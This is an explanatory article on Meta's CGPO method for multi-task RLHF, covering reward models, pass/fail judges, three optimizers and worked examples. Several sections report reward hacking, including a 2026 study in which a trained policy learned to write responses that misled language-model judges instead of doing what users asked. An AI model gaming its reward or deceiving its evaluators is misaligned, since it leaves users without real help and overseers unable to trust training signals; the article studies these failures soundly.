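# Constrained Generative Policy Optimization: Meta's mixture-of-judges method for training a language model on several tasks at once

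## RLHF and the two problems CGPO addresses

Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO) is a method for the reinforcement-learning stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to produce responses that people prefer. Xu, Helenowski and 18 colleagues at Meta proposed it in *The Perfect Blend*, published on September 30, 2024, as a way to train one model on several kinds of task at once. CGPO sorts prompts by task and gives each task a suitable reward model, which scores responses. It also adds judges, which are scripts or language models that pass or fail a response on one stated requirement. A response that fails earns no credit for a high reward score. Xu and colleagues designed the method to fix two weaknesses in the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

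### The standard pipeline

Before RLHF begins, a language model has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It can therefore assign a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is a policy, and RLHF shifts its probabilities toward better responses.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) laid out the three steps that most later RLHF work follows, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses written by people. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step and a team of 40 contractors for its labeling work.

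In the second step, people compare responses instead of writing them. The contractors ranked different responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned to predict their choices. This is the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The link between the numbers and the human choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. For a prompt s and two responses a and b, with scores r(s, a) and r(s, b), it reads:

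P(people prefer a to b) = σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under this formula, the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to give higher scores to the responses people preferred. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave these chances unchanged, so a score of 4 on one prompt need not mean the same thing as a score of 4 on another.

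The third step is optimization, and here the methods divide. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others. It does so in small steps, by removing the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. The quantity it maximizes, averaged over prompts and responses, is usually

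r(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

where π is the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The second term is a KL limit, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that log-ratio. It restrains how far the policy may drift from its starting model. In standard RLHF it takes the form of a penalty whose strength is β; other methods, CGPO among them, use a hard cap.

The recipe spread because it worked well. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

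PPO is expensive, since it must keep several large models running and generate fresh text throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO. They showed that the best policy under the objective above determines the reward: up to a constant for each prompt, the reward of a response equals β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the best policy and the starting model. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula removes the reward model altogether. What remains is a loss that the policy can minimize directly on stored preference pairs:

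−log σ(β log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) − β log(π(b | s) / π₀(b | s)))

Here a is the response people preferred and b is the one they rejected. Each update makes a more likely relative to b, and updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

PPO is thus an online method, while DPO in its basic form is offline. An online method trains on responses the policy currently writes, so it can find and reinforce ones that aren't in the dataset. An offline method learns only from responses collected beforehand. It takes less compute and is more stable, but it gets no feedback on new mistakes the policy makes as it changes. One weakness of online methods, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) points out, is that the reward model must keep scoring new text that may look unlike anything in its training data.

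### Reward hacking

A reward model estimates human preference, and an optimizer will exploit its errors. In reward hacking, the reward score rises while the quality it should measure stays the same or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in an experiment described in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, used its labels to train smaller reward models, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then began to fall. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

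That experiment concerns the effects of optimizing for too long. Xu and colleagues also give an example of a simpler fault, in which the reward model scores the wrong response higher from the outset. The problem is to calculate 9 × 12/7 × (−35/36), which equals −15. One response gets −15, but another drops the minus sign while canceling common factors and gets 15. The reward model scored the wrong answer 4.75 and the right answer 4.59.

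By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.16 means a 54% chance that people would prefer the wrong answer, so the reward model scored the two almost equally. This is unsurprising because the responses differ in little except the sign. Both cancel factors step by step and end with a clearly stated answer. Xu and colleagues argue that preference-based reward models in general struggle with such fine-grained criteria, including whether code works. In their safety example, the question was about little-known things that can kill instantly. A response that went straight into a list scored 0.37, while a more cautious one, which they considered better, scored −0.44. These hand-picked examples do not establish how often the reward model errs.

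The standard defense is the KL limit, but the arithmetic example shows why it is not enough. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to the penalized objective, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The odds of the wrong answer against the right one therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.16/β). Suppose the starting model gives the right answer, −15, twice as often as 15, and β is 0.1. The factor is then about 5, and after training the model gives 15 about two and a half times as often as −15. With a much stronger penalty, β = 1, the factor is only 1.17 and the right answer keeps most of its lead, but the penalty equally weakens everything the reward model gets right. The KL limit controls how much the policy learns from the reward model and contains no information about which answer is correct,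 so no setting of β brings the factor below 1, as correcting the error would require.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when a KL limit suffices, treating the reward score as true quality plus an error. If the error is rarely extreme and is independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty lets true quality grow without bound, provided that quality has no upper limit. If extreme errors are common enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the starting model and being no better than it. Two open reward models they tested looked mostly like the first case. However, they caution that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. It would fail, for example, if a reward model systematically overlooked a dropped minus sign.

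### Conflicting goals

The second problem appears when one model has to serve several purposes. A single score for "what people prefer" can hide a conflict between, say, helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user asking how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organized answer is more helpful, but a refusal is more harmless. The usual remedy is to train a separate reward model for each quality and use the same weighted sum of their scores for every prompt.

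Xu and colleagues object that no single set of reward weights suits every prompt. They give the example of weighting helpfulness at 90% and harmlessness at 10%, which may work well on safe prompts but produce risky responses to dangerous ones. To illustrate with invented scores from 0 to 1, suppose a user asks how to make a bomb. Instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, for a weighted total of 0.81. A refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a total of 0.19. Training on this total would teach the model to give the instructions.

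Reversing the weights causes a different failure. The question "How to kill the lights" is innocent but contains an alarming word. A plain answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness but, because of that word, only 0.8 for harmlessness, giving a weighted total of 0.81. A refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness totals 0.91, so the model learns to refuse. Intermediate weights may work for both prompts, but someone has to find them by trial and error, and the next pair of prompts may need different ones.

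Much of this conflict comes from the scoring. As Xu and colleagues note, a large enough model could in principle be fully helpful on safe prompts and fully careful on harmful ones, because the two sets of prompts do not overlap. The summed reward, however, scores responses to each kind of prompt partly on a goal that belongs to the other. CGPO instead scores each task with its own reward model. Xu and colleagues also criticize standard RLHF for using the same KL limit and the same number of generated responses per prompt for every task, although math problems may benefit from many attempts and casual conversation may not.

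Adding reward models together also makes reward hacking harder to control. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. They used two rewards, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching its intent. When they optimized either reward alone, a separate quality measure rose and then fell, as in the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The best stopping point for the two rewards together differed from the best points for each alone. Stopping training early can prevent hacking of a single reward model, but with several there may be no stopping point that suits them all. The study was small and measured quality with an average of automatic text metrics, so it is better evidence that the interaction exists than of how strong it is in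 a large model.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes one goal and treats the rest as requirements, instead of adding the goals together. In its usual form, the policy maximizes its average reward while keeping the average of each other measure above (or below) a threshold.

Most methods enforce the thresholds by learning a penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each requirement during training. Suppose the requirement is that 95% of math answers be correct and the policy gets 80% right. The weight on correctness then rises in proportion to the 15-point shortfall, and correctness counts for more in the next policy update. Once the policy exceeds 95%, the weight falls and the main reward regains its influence. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights, so nobody has to guess the right weights in advance.

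Moskovitz and colleagues applied this technique to RLHF to address reward hacking. Their two most successful variants keep the policy as close as possible to the starting model while bringing each reward to the point beyond which it stops being a useful guide. Both variants outperformed PPO with fixed weights on the GPT-2 task. In the same month, Dai and colleagues applied learned weights to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They maximized a helpfulness score subject to a limit on the average score from a second model trained to detect harm. They had first required every response to be harmless, but switched to a limit on the average because the stricter condition was hard to optimize.

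When penalty weights are learned, the policy and the weights keep changing in response to each other, and noisy estimates can make the weights swing. Moskovitz and colleagues had to confine their weights to a narrow range to keep training stable, and a third variant did worse than their best two, which they attributed to instability. Xu and colleagues considered this kind of update too complicated for large language models and designed CGPO's optimizers to work without it. CGPO has no penalty weight to learn because its judges decide separately whether each response meets the requirements. Later work has also dropped the learned weight; *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, uses a fixed penalty instead.

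The choice of constraints probably matters more than the absence of weights. Moskovitz et al. and Dai et al. base their constraints on further scores, which have flaws of their own. In the arithmetic example, no reweighting of the reward model would have made it give −15 the higher score. Some of CGPO's judges use information that the reward model lacks, such as the known answer to a math problem. This helps only as far as the judges are accurate, and for qualities like factuality or safety the judge is itself a language model.

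### Rewards from automatic checks

When a script can check the answer, training may not need a reward model. Two months after the CGPO paper, *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A response receives a fixed reward if it is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. In the arithmetic example, −15 would receive the full reward and 15 would receive zero, however well either response was written. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on rewards of this kind, and RLVR became the standard approach for mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. CGPO's judges for math and code make the same sort of check, but CGPO also keeps the reward model.

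Most conversational responses can't be checked against a correct answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that RLVR does not extend easily to such tasks, where reward models and language-model judges remain the main source of feedback. Reward hacking also occurs in these tasks. When they trained policies against judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the judges' scores rose steadily, but scores from the stronger model that had supplied the judges' training labels eventually fell.

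## Preparing a run: tasks, reward models, judges and starting model

A CGPO run needs prompts sorted by task, reward models, judges and a starting model. Xu and colleagues assembled theirs mostly from public datasets and Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of open-weight models.

### Sorting the prompts

Every prompt belongs to exactly one task. A team can sort prompts while collecting them, or have a language model classify them afterwards using definitions of the categories.

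Xu and colleagues used five tasks. General chat covers ordinary conversation and requests for information. Instruction following uses prompts that set exact requirements for the form of the answer, such as two paragraphs. Math and coding are combined into one task. The engagement task trains the model to give responses that users will like, and its training signal derives from the like or dislike that people gave each response while chatting with a model. The harmful-intent task uses adversarial prompts that people wrote to elicit unsafe responses.

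Much of the sorting followed from the choice of datasets. The math prompts come from three collections totaling about 112,000 problems, and the coding prompts come from APPS, a collection of about 7,000. The general chat prompts are more mixed, combining two sets of chatbot conversations with quiz and science questions (from TriviaQA and ARC) and XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated caution.

Many prompts come with an answer key. A math problem has its final answer, and a coding problem has unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs and check the outputs. The trivia question "Who was President when the first Peanuts cartoon was published?" has the answer "Harry S. Truman". An instruction-following prompt has a label for its requirement, such as "english_capital" for an answer in English capitals. CGPO's most reliable judges depend on these keys. If a user asks for code in a general-chat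 conversation, there are no stored tests and no judge checks whether the code works.

### Assigning reward models

The five tasks share three reward models. The helpfulness model, which Meta built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, scores general chat, instruction following, and math and coding. Xu and colleagues observed a positive correlation among these tasks and expected one model trained on the combined preference data to do better than three trained on separate parts. This is consistent with the rest of CGPO, which separates reward models to keep conflicting goals apart, because a clear, relevant answer is desirable in all three tasks. However, they report no comparison between the shared model and separate ones, and the shared model scored the answer with the wrong sign higher in the arithmetic example.

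Meta built the engagement reward model in two stages. The team first fine-tuned a classifier on real interactions to predict whether a user would like a response. They then took 129,692 prompts from a large collection of chatbot conversations, generated four responses to each, and paired the response the classifier scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Meta trained the reward model on these preference pairs, treating the classifier's predictions as the truth, so the reward model can inherit the classifier's mistakes.

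The safety model is much smaller, with 8 billion parameters. It was trained on human-labeled comparisons between responses to potentially harmful prompts.

| Task | Reward model | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | Helpfulness | False refusal; factuality (quiz and science questions only) |
| Instruction following | Helpfulness | Instruction rules |
| Math and coding | Helpfulness | Final-answer match for math; unit tests for code |
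| Engagement | Engagement | None specific to this task |
| Harmful intent | Safety | Safety |

The table shows the judges whose role in each task is clear from their descriptions. Xu and colleagues also apply the refusal judge to a second task and list a "style" judge for two tasks without describing what it checks. Anyone reproducing the method would have to design their own style judge or leave it out.

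### What each judge checks

Scripts check the requirements that have exact answers. For math, the prompt tells the model to end with the words "The final answer is" followed by the answer, and a script compares that answer with the stored one. The script ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess also passes. For code, the judge runs the program against the stored unit tests.

The instruction judge applies string rules for more than 30 kinds of request, such as length, number of paragraphs or particular keywords. These rules check only form. For example, one training prompt is a question about the architectural styles of European churches that must be answered in capital letters. A response in capitals passes even if it gets the architecture wrong, and only the helpfulness model's score can penalize the error.

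Language models make the remaining checks. The factuality judge is Llama 3 70B Instruct with no further training. It is given the question, the stored answer and the response, and told to reply TRUE or FALSE on whether the response contains the stored answer. Xu and colleagues introduce this judge as a remedy for hallucination, but it doesn't check the response's other claims. A response that correctly names Truman and then invents a date for the cartoon should therefore pass.

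For safety, Xu and colleagues added Llama Guard 2 because the safety reward model was not accurate enough on its own. Llama Guard 2 is a classifier that Meta had fine-tuned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It receives a conversation and a list of categories of unsafe content, and labels the last turn safe or unsafe. Since the classifier and the reward model derive from the same base model, they may make some of the same mistakes, and neither has reference answers to correct them.

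The refusal judge is a third model of that size. Meta fine-tuned it on responses labeled as refusals or non-refusals, and it takes only the response as input.

Each of these language-model judges reaches its verdict in one step: it compares the probabilities of two possible next tokens, such as TRUE and FALSE, and takes the more probable one as its verdict. For the refusal judge, True means that the response fails. Xu and colleagues write that language-model judges can also give reasons for their verdicts, but this procedure does not let them reason first. The procedure takes little compute, which matters when several judges have to check every response in a large batch.

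### Combining the verdicts

A response passes only if every judge assigned to it passes it. If each judge returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the combined verdict y is the product of the M separate verdicts:

y = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_M

The product of the judges' scores is zero if any score is zero, so a response must pass every judge. In the Peanuts example, "Harry S. Truman" passes both the refusal judge and the factuality judge. "Dwight Eisenhower" passes the refusal judge but fails the factuality judge, so it fails overall.

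The pseudocode in Xu and colleagues' paper has the symbol for OR at this step, but the rule requires AND. With OR, "Dwight Eisenhower" would pass simply because it is not a refusal. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the surrounding text states the rule correctly, but a programmer who copied the pseudocode literally would lose much of the judges' protection.

Under the AND rule, the judges' mistakes also accumulate. If three judges each wrongly fail 5% of good responses, and their errors are independent, the mixture fails about 14% of good responses. Adding a judge can never make the mixture more lenient, so a poor judge can do harm even alongside several good ones.

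Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, has implemented the rule as AllTrueJudge in TRL, its open-source library for training language models. TRL's *Judges* documentation credits it to the CGPO paper. AllTrueJudge returns 1 only if every judge returns 1, and it reserves −1 for cases where a judge fails to give a valid verdict. TRL includes none of Meta's judges, so users have to write or train their own. Since version 1.0, TRL has kept all its judges in an experimental module that may change at any time. That status is weak evidence about the rule's merit, because Hugging Face's *Paper Index* also lists the library's PPO trainer as experimental.

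### Where the judges go wrong

Exact checks can reject good responses. For example, a correct math answer in the wrong format may not match the pattern. This error is fairly harmless because the prompt states the format and the policy can learn to follow it.

Unit tests can impose requirements that the prompt never mentions. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the task is to write a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The third test uses the inputs (11, 12, 14, 13) and (17, 15, 14, 13) and expects (13, 14). A function that returns the common elements in the order of the first list would pass the first test, but it would fail the third by returning (14, 13). The prompt does not specify sorted output, so a reasonable program is marked wrong just as a broken one would be, and the policy cannot learn from the prompt what it did wrong.

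A more serious limitation is that the refusal judge receives only the response, so it cannot distinguish a false refusal from a proper one. If the model replies "I can't help with that", the judge's input is the same whether the prompt was "How to kill the lights" or a request for bomb-making instructions. The judge therefore works only if the prompts have been sorted so that every refusal in the task is a mistake. If a request for bomb-making instructions ended up in general chat, the judge would mark refusals as failures and the helpfulness model would score the remaining responses. General chat includes real users' conversations, which may well contain such requests.

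People also misjudge code by its appearance, as one of Xu and colleagues' own examples of reward hacking shows. The problem is to write a function that decides whether a number is a perfect cube. The reward model gave 1.8 to a response containing a long list of supposed cubes, and 0.96 to a response explaining that it will check whether the cube root is an integer. Xu and colleagues labeled the first response "low" quality and the second "high", and they present the scores as an error by the reward model.

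Neither program works. The list contains a stray word that would stop the code from running. The "high" quality response describes the right method, but its code takes the integer square root (the square root rounded down), cubes it and compares the result with the original number. For 27, the square root is about 5.2, which rounds down to 5, so the function computes 5³ = 125 and wrongly returns False. It gets 0, 1 and 8 right but rejects every larger cube. A unit test with 27 would expose the error. The example is therefore good evidence for using a judge that runs the code, but weak evidence that the reward model ranked the pair wrongly.

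### Training against language-model judges

A judge that is accurate on existing responses may become less accurate during training, because the policy changes in response to its verdicts. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested this in March 2026. Their "gold-standard" judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges, Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Finally, they trained several policies to earn high scores from the smaller judges and had the gold-standard judge score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

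Judges with and without reasoning performed similarly on a fixed set of responses. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.3. But every policy trained with a judge without reasoning learned to hack the reward. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, the policies' gold-standard scores kept rising along with their training scores.

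When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policy they examined most closely, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to write responses that misled the judges instead of doing what the user asked. It did so consistently in more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold-standard judge gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. The responses also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, GPT-4.1 preferred them to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

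The reasoning judges were trained on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left the written reasoning out of the judges' training, policies trained against those judges went back to ordinary reward hacking. One possible explanation is that a judge trained on a stronger model's reasoning also picks up some of that model's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to mislead one can mislead both.

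CGPO's language-model judges also give a verdict without reasoning, as did the judges that performed worse in this study. The comparison is not direct, however. In Liu and colleagues' experiment the judge's score was the reward, so the policy gained from every increase in it. CGPO's judges only pass or fail a response, and the reward for a response that passes then depends on a separate model. This probably weakens the incentive to mislead judges but does not remove it. On a prompt where most honest attempts fail, a response that misleads the judge into passing it still has an advantage over them.

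The risk also varies by judge. A script that compares two numbers is hard to fool, and the factuality judge at least receives a true answer to check against. The safety and refusal judges receive only the text itself, so the findings of Liu and colleagues are most worrying for those two.

### The warm-up model

To prepare the starting model, Xu and colleagues first put the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model through supervised fine-tuning. They then added a warm-up of 3,000 DPO steps, using all the preference data used to train the reward models. Most RLHF work would start reinforcement learning directly after supervised fine-tuning.

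The preference data used to train the reward model is also used to train the starting model with DPO. According to the paper, this helps because a reward model passes on the data only indirectly, by scoring what the policy writes. If the policy rarely writes anything as good as the preferred responses in the dataset, it benefits little from them. DPO trains on those responses directly, so the policy enters the online stage already writing better responses.

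The warm-up changes the model only moderately. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares its responses with those of a fixed GPT-4 model, rose from 10.9% to 13.3%. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, stayed at 44%.

To test this step, Xu and colleagues ran CGPO with its policy-gradient optimizer, CRPG, from three starting points: the fine-tuned model, the warm-up model, and a model trained for 14,000 steps with DPO. Starting from the warm-up model gave better results than starting from the fine-tuned model on every benchmark they tracked except GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

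The model with 14,000 steps of DPO started with higher scores but did not finish ahead of the others. Late in training, its performance declined on helpfulness, science questions, MATH and coding problems with worked examples in the prompt. Xu and colleagues suggest that long DPO training leaves a policy too concentrated on the responses it already favors, which limits exploration. That is plausible for an online method, but they did not test it separately. The choice of starting model also matters because the KL limit restricts how far a run can move away from a poor one.

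The heavily trained DPO model did not beat the warm-up model on every benchmark, although the paper describes it as significantly better on all of them. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 59% without worked examples, against 15% for the warm-up model. On MBPP, a similar set, it was slightly worse, at 49% against 51%, and on Arena-Hard the two were level within the margin of error.

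The helpfulness results in this comparison are less certain than the rest. Running GPT-4 evaluations throughout training was too expensive, so Xu and colleagues instead used the average score from another reward model, which they trained on responses ranked by a strong language model. They measured that score on the same prompts used to train this reward model, and acknowledge that it may have overfitted to them. The math and coding results do not depend on this score and reasonably support a short DPO warm-up, but they do not show that 3,000 steps is the best length, because Xu and colleagues tried nothing between 3,000 and 14,000.

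## Updating the model: three optimizers and a worked example

Once the tasks, reward models, judges and warm-up model are ready, training repeats a loop in which the policy generates responses, the judges and reward models assess them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy. Xu and colleagues offer three optimizers, which differ mainly in how they handle failed responses.

### The training loop

For a single task, the goal is a constrained problem (equation 4 in the CGPO paper):

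maximize the average of r(s, a)

subject to P((s, a) ∈ Σ) ≥ 1 and KL(π, π₀) ≤ KLmax

The prompts s come from the task, and the responses a come from the policy π. Σ is the set of prompt–response pairs that pass every judge. KLmax is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, π₀. No probability exceeds 1, so the first condition means that every response from the policy must pass every judge.

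A language model cannot meet that condition exactly, because it gives some small probability to almost any string of tokens. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, used CGPO to train models that correct their own math, and they write the condition as a probability above 0. Almost any model meets that version before training starts. All three optimizers make passing responses more likely, and two also make failing ones less likely, but none enforces either version of the condition.

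In each iteration, the policy generates K responses to each prompt in a batch from the task. The judges sort the responses into those that pass every check and those that fail at least one. The optimizer then updates the policy using this split and the reward model's scores, and the next iteration samples from the updated policy. Meta ran 600 of these updates with a global batch size of 1,024.

### The calibrated reward

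A reward model's raw scores are not comparable across prompts. If scores run from 3 to 5 on one prompt and from −2 to 0 on another, an optimizer that compared them would rank the worst response to the first prompt above the best response to the second.

CGPO therefore compares each response with a fixed baseline response ā to the same prompt:

R(s, a) = σ(r(s, a) − r(s, ā))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the calibrated reward R estimates the probability that people would prefer the response to the baseline. Any constant that the reward model adds to all scores on a prompt cancels out. R also stays between 0 and 1, so one extreme score can't dominate an update.

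The baseline can be a reference answer from the fine-tuning data, the preferred response from a preference pair, or a response that the starting model writes before reinforcement learning begins. The choice affects how much the policy can learn. If the starting model wrote the baseline, calibrated rewards average about 0.5 at first, where σ is steepest. If the baseline is a far better reference answer, they are near 0, where σ is almost flat. A one-point gap in raw reward between two responses becomes a 0.23 gap in calibrated reward when the weaker response ties with the baseline, but only 0.01 when it trails the baseline by five points.

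Calibration never changes the ranking of responses to the same prompt, so it can't correct a reward model that scores a wrong answer above a right one.

### CRPG

CRPG (calibrated-regularized policy gradient) is the closest of the three to PPO. It sets the reward of every failed response to 0 and leaves passing responses with their calibrated reward. It then multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks as the response nears the KL limit:

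max(1 − log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) / KLmax, 0)

Suppose the limit is 10 and the policy has become 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain response. The log-ratio is 2, so the response keeps 80% of its reward. At a log-ratio of 10, it would keep none. A response that has become less likely than it was at the start has its reward multiplied by more than 1, which pulls the policy back toward the starting model.

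This factor removes any reward for drifting further on a given response. Xu and colleagues write that it strictly bounds the overall drift, but an update that targets one response also changes the probabilities of others, so the factor discourages overshooting but cannot rule it out.

Finally, CRPG subtracts the batch's mean reward from each response's reward. The difference determines how strongly the update raises that response's probability, or lowers it if the difference is negative. Because the mean covers many prompts, CRPG needs rewards on a common scale, which the calibration supplies.

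### CODPO

CODPO (constrained online direct preference optimization) turns the judges' verdicts into preference pairs. For each prompt, it pairs the highest-scoring response that passed with the lowest-scoring one that failed, and applies the DPO loss with the passing response as the preferred one. DPO alone can lower the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. CODPO therefore adds a term that rewards a higher probability for the passing response, scaled by its length.

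The update rule for CODPO (equation 15) appears to have the wrong sign. The paper defines the per-pair quantity as log σ(…), which should increase during training, but the rule subtracts its gradient. Training with the printed rule would raise the probability of the failed response relative to the other response in the pair.

CODPO trains against the lowest-scoring failure, so it can miss reward hacking, which produces failed responses with high scores. If a prompt yields one wrong answer that scores 4.75 and another that scores 2, CODPO trains against only the second. This may be one reason CODPO was the weakest of the three optimizers in Meta's tests, though Xu and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

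### CRRAFT

CRRAFT (calibrated-regularized reward ranking fine-tuning) extends RAFT, an earlier method that samples several responses, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the policy on it. CRRAFT first discards every response that fails a judge or exceeds the KL limit. It then trains on the highest-scoring response left, with a weight equal to its calibrated reward, so an excellent response affects training more than a mediocre one that was the best of its set.

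The paper writes the drift as one logarithm divided by another, but the intended formula must be the logarithm of the ratio, as in CRPG.

CRRAFT never trains against a failed response. Failures become less likely only because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

The optimizers also differ when the judges agree about every response to a prompt:

| Optimizer | All responses fail | All responses pass |
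|---|---|---|
| CRPG | Pushes all of them down, provided that something else in the batch earned a reward | Favors those with above-average rewards |
| CODPO | Skips the prompt | Pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one |
| CRRAFT | Trains on the baseline response if it passes the judges; otherwise skips the prompt | Trains on the highest-scoring response within the KL limit |

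CRRAFT's fallback helps on hard prompts because the policy can learn from a stored reference answer when all K of its own attempts fail. When every response passes, all three optimizers depend on the reward model alone, so its errors affect the update.

### A worked example

The arithmetic problem from Xu and colleagues shows how much difference a judge makes. The reward model gave 4.75 to the wrong answer (15) and 4.59 to the right one (−15). Suppose the baseline response scores 4.0, the KL factor leaves both responses with 80% of their reward, and the batch contains only these two.

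The calibrated rewards are σ(0.75) = 0.679 for the wrong answer and σ(0.59) = 0.643 for the right one. CRPG then gives:

| | Wrong answer (15) | Right answer (−15) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4.75 | 4.59 |
| Calibrated reward | 0.679 | 0.643 |
| After the KL factor | 0.543 | 0.515 |
| Push without a judge | +0.014 | −0.014 |
| Reward with a judge | 0 | 0.515 |
| Push with a judge | −0.257 | +0.257 |

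Without a judge, the policy slowly learns to drop the minus sign. Adding a judge reverses the direction of the push and makes it 18 times as large. Judges' verdicts therefore dominate the update whenever they differ between answers, even when they are wrong. If a judge passed only the wrong answer, the push toward that answer would be 0.272, 19 times the push from the reward model's own error.

CODPO takes −15 as the preferred response and 15 as the rejected one. It uses the scores only to select the pair, so they do not affect the size of the update. Both responses have the same log-ratio between the current policy and the starting model, so the log-ratios cancel and the DPO part of the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693, the value for any pair the policy has not yet learned to separate. CRRAFT discards 15 and trains on −15 with a weight of 0.643. Without the judge, it would have trained on 15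 with a weight of 0.679.

The baseline score of 4.0 is an assumption, and the result depends on it. If the baseline had scored 7.0, the right answer's calibrated reward would be 0.082, and CRPG's push toward that answer would shrink from 0.257 to 0.033.

### Failed responses and the batch mean

A failed response never gets a positive weight in the CRPG update. Its reward is 0 and no reward in the batch is lower, so its reward minus the batch mean is at most 0.

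Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most RLVR training uses, lacks this property. It compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can reinforce failures when rewards are graded. In the paper's experiments, which trained a model to judge pairs of solutions, a wrong verdict earned −1 or −2 depending on how wrong it was. If four attempts earn −2, −2, −2 and −1, the average is −1.75. The last attempt is 0.75 above that, so it is reinforced although it is wrong. In one batch from early in training, 18% of all responses were failures that were reinforced in this way.

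One proposed remedy is to stop the average reward from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct. The gains were small. A model trained this way on coding problems scored 61.7% on math, compared with 60.2% for GRPO, but 65.5% on coding, compared with 67.1%.

CRPG avoids the flaw because a failure earns the lowest possible reward, and GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards avoids it for the same reason. Both methods therefore treat a near miss the same as nonsense. Unlike that version of GRPO, CRPG can also push a *correct* response down. If a correct answer has a reward of 0.3 in a batch that averages 0.5, its push is −0.2. This is most likely for correct answers to which the reward model gives low scores.

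### Multiplying a check by a preference score

RLVR gives every correct answer the same reward. CRPG multiplies the pass/fail result by a preference score, so a correct answer with a calibrated reward of 0.8 gets four times as much as one with 0.2. This should favor clear explanations among correct answers, but it also reintroduces the reward model's biases into tasks where a script has already checked what matters most. Zhao and colleagues used a simpler method for math. They ran RAFT within CGPO, used correctness (0 or 1) as the reward, and dropped prompts for which the policy produced no correct answers.

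Better evidence supports the general idea of withholding one reward until a response has earned another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition math with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length limit was easier to learn, and the model learned it first. Reducing the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

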